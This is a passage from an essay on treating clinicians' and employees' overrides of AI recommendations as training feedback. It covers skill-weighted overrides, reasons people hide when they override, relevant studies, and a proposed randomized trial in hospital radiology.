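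| "No time to discuss it today, will do it next week" | A practical constraint | Leave it out of the training data |
| "I've never started anyone on this drug, so I referred her" | Self-protection or lack of skill | Offer support and keep recommending the drug |

If a developer counts all five as evidence against the drug, the system may stop recommending it to patients who need it. Singh and colleagues give the example of 35 out of 50 doctors who decline because they are unsure how to manage the treatment. Agreement can also mislead, because a clinician who accepts 95% of recommendations may not be evaluating them.

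Their proposed remedy gives more weight to overrides by clinicians skilled in the relevant area. It adds a skill weight to the formula for comparing clips of behaviour, and this weight works much like attention in Merker and colleagues' robot model.

Low weights don't solve the problem when many people make the same mistake. Suppose the drug and the alternative differ in value by 1, and all 50 doctors have a weight of 0.2. Each override is then only e^0.2, or about 1.2, times as likely if the drug is the worse choice as if it is the better one. But there are 20 more overrides than acceptances (35 against 15), so the combined result is e^(20 × 0.2), or about 55, times as likely if the drug is worse. Singh and colleagues therefore also want to train a separate model of each clinician's skills, and to use overrides caused by lack of skill for that model instead. Their software would have to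 infer the cause of an override from patterns of behaviour, because clinicians don't normally state it. The framework comes from a company's work with clinicians, and the company has not yet published a test of the framework's predictions.

In other fields too, it matters who made the override. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, describes a study of 62 judges in which some outperformed the algorithm's recommendations. These judges seemed better at picking out what was relevant from information the algorithm didn't have. Training on all the judges' overrides equally would mix their knowledge with other judges' mistakes.

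### Reasons that employees will record honestly

Asking for a reason need not take long. In *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, radiologists wanted to mark an output as wrong, show where the error was and optionally add a brief comment. They especially wanted to report repeated false alarms, such as an AI mistaking heart-monitor leads for disease. The healthcare workers who commented on GPT-3.5's medical rationales could see the whole passage it had used, but a developer reading "wrong" in a hospital log may not have access to what the radiologist knew.

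People are least likely to admit that they made a decision to protect themselves. A nurse who refers a patient because she fears blame may write "complex case". This explanation is plausible but unfaithful, as a model's rationale can be, because it leaves out her actual reason.

Concern about appearances can also lead people to replace an AI's advice with worse answers. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), an experiment on people's concern for their image, participants knew the AI was right 85% of the time. Those in the treatment group followed its advice 4.5 percentage points less often, and their overall accuracy was 2.7 points lower. By the paper's estimate, the answers they used in place of the AI's were right only about 25% of the time, so a model trained on those overrides would mostly learn errors.

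Recruiting News Network's *When Employees Are Held Accountable for AI-Generated Decisions* describes a German bank where loan officers were responsible for automated decisions they couldn't change. Employees asked to explain an AI's decisions sometimes reshaped or hid them to protect their credibility. The bank's log would contain no overrides, which a developer could mistake for the loan officers' agreement.

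An organisation can make it safer for staff to give honest reasons by keeping those reasons out of performance reviews and letting staff report a doubt without having to override the decision. It can also check reasons against other evidence, such as a test result showing that potassium was high or a clinic rule requiring a cardiologist to approve the drug. It is much harder to check whether someone was afraid of blame.

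### An experiment on colleagues' records

Ehsan and colleagues' pricing study measured what people understood from a mock-up and what they said they would charge. Participants did not correct a working model, so the claim that a record of colleagues' decisions would improve feedback is an inference. The researchers describe their findings as formative, meant to guide further design.

Testing it requires cases with known answers, and live sales rarely provide them. If a seller charges $80 and wins the contract, nobody learns whether the client would have paid $100. Mammograms would work better because biopsies and later examinations can show who was right.

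Researchers could randomly assign whole hospitals to two groups, since colleagues in the same hospital would talk to each other. Radiologists in one group would see the AI's finding and its explanation. Those in the other would also see what colleagues had decided in similar cases and why. Everyone could override the AI and record a reason. The researchers would mix in old cases of three kinds:

- The AI was right.
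- The AI was wrong because it lacked a fact in the patient's notes, such as an earlier operation that left a scar.
- A colleague's comment in the record pointed to the wrong answer, which would reveal copying.

They would then compare how often each group accepted correct findings and overrode wrong ones, and whether the recorded reasons matched the actual causes of the errors. To find out whether the model learned anything from the feedback, they would train one copy on each group's feedback and test both on new patients.

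Half of the hospitals in each group could tell staff that their head of department would read their reasons with names attached. The other half could tell staff that only the developer would see the reasons, without names. A difference between the named and unnamed reasons would show how much of the feedback was self-protection. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) put paid workers under similar pressure in an experiment. The workers knew that the researchers were tracking whether they adopted the AI's recommendations, and that feedback from an HR specialist would influence who got a second job.
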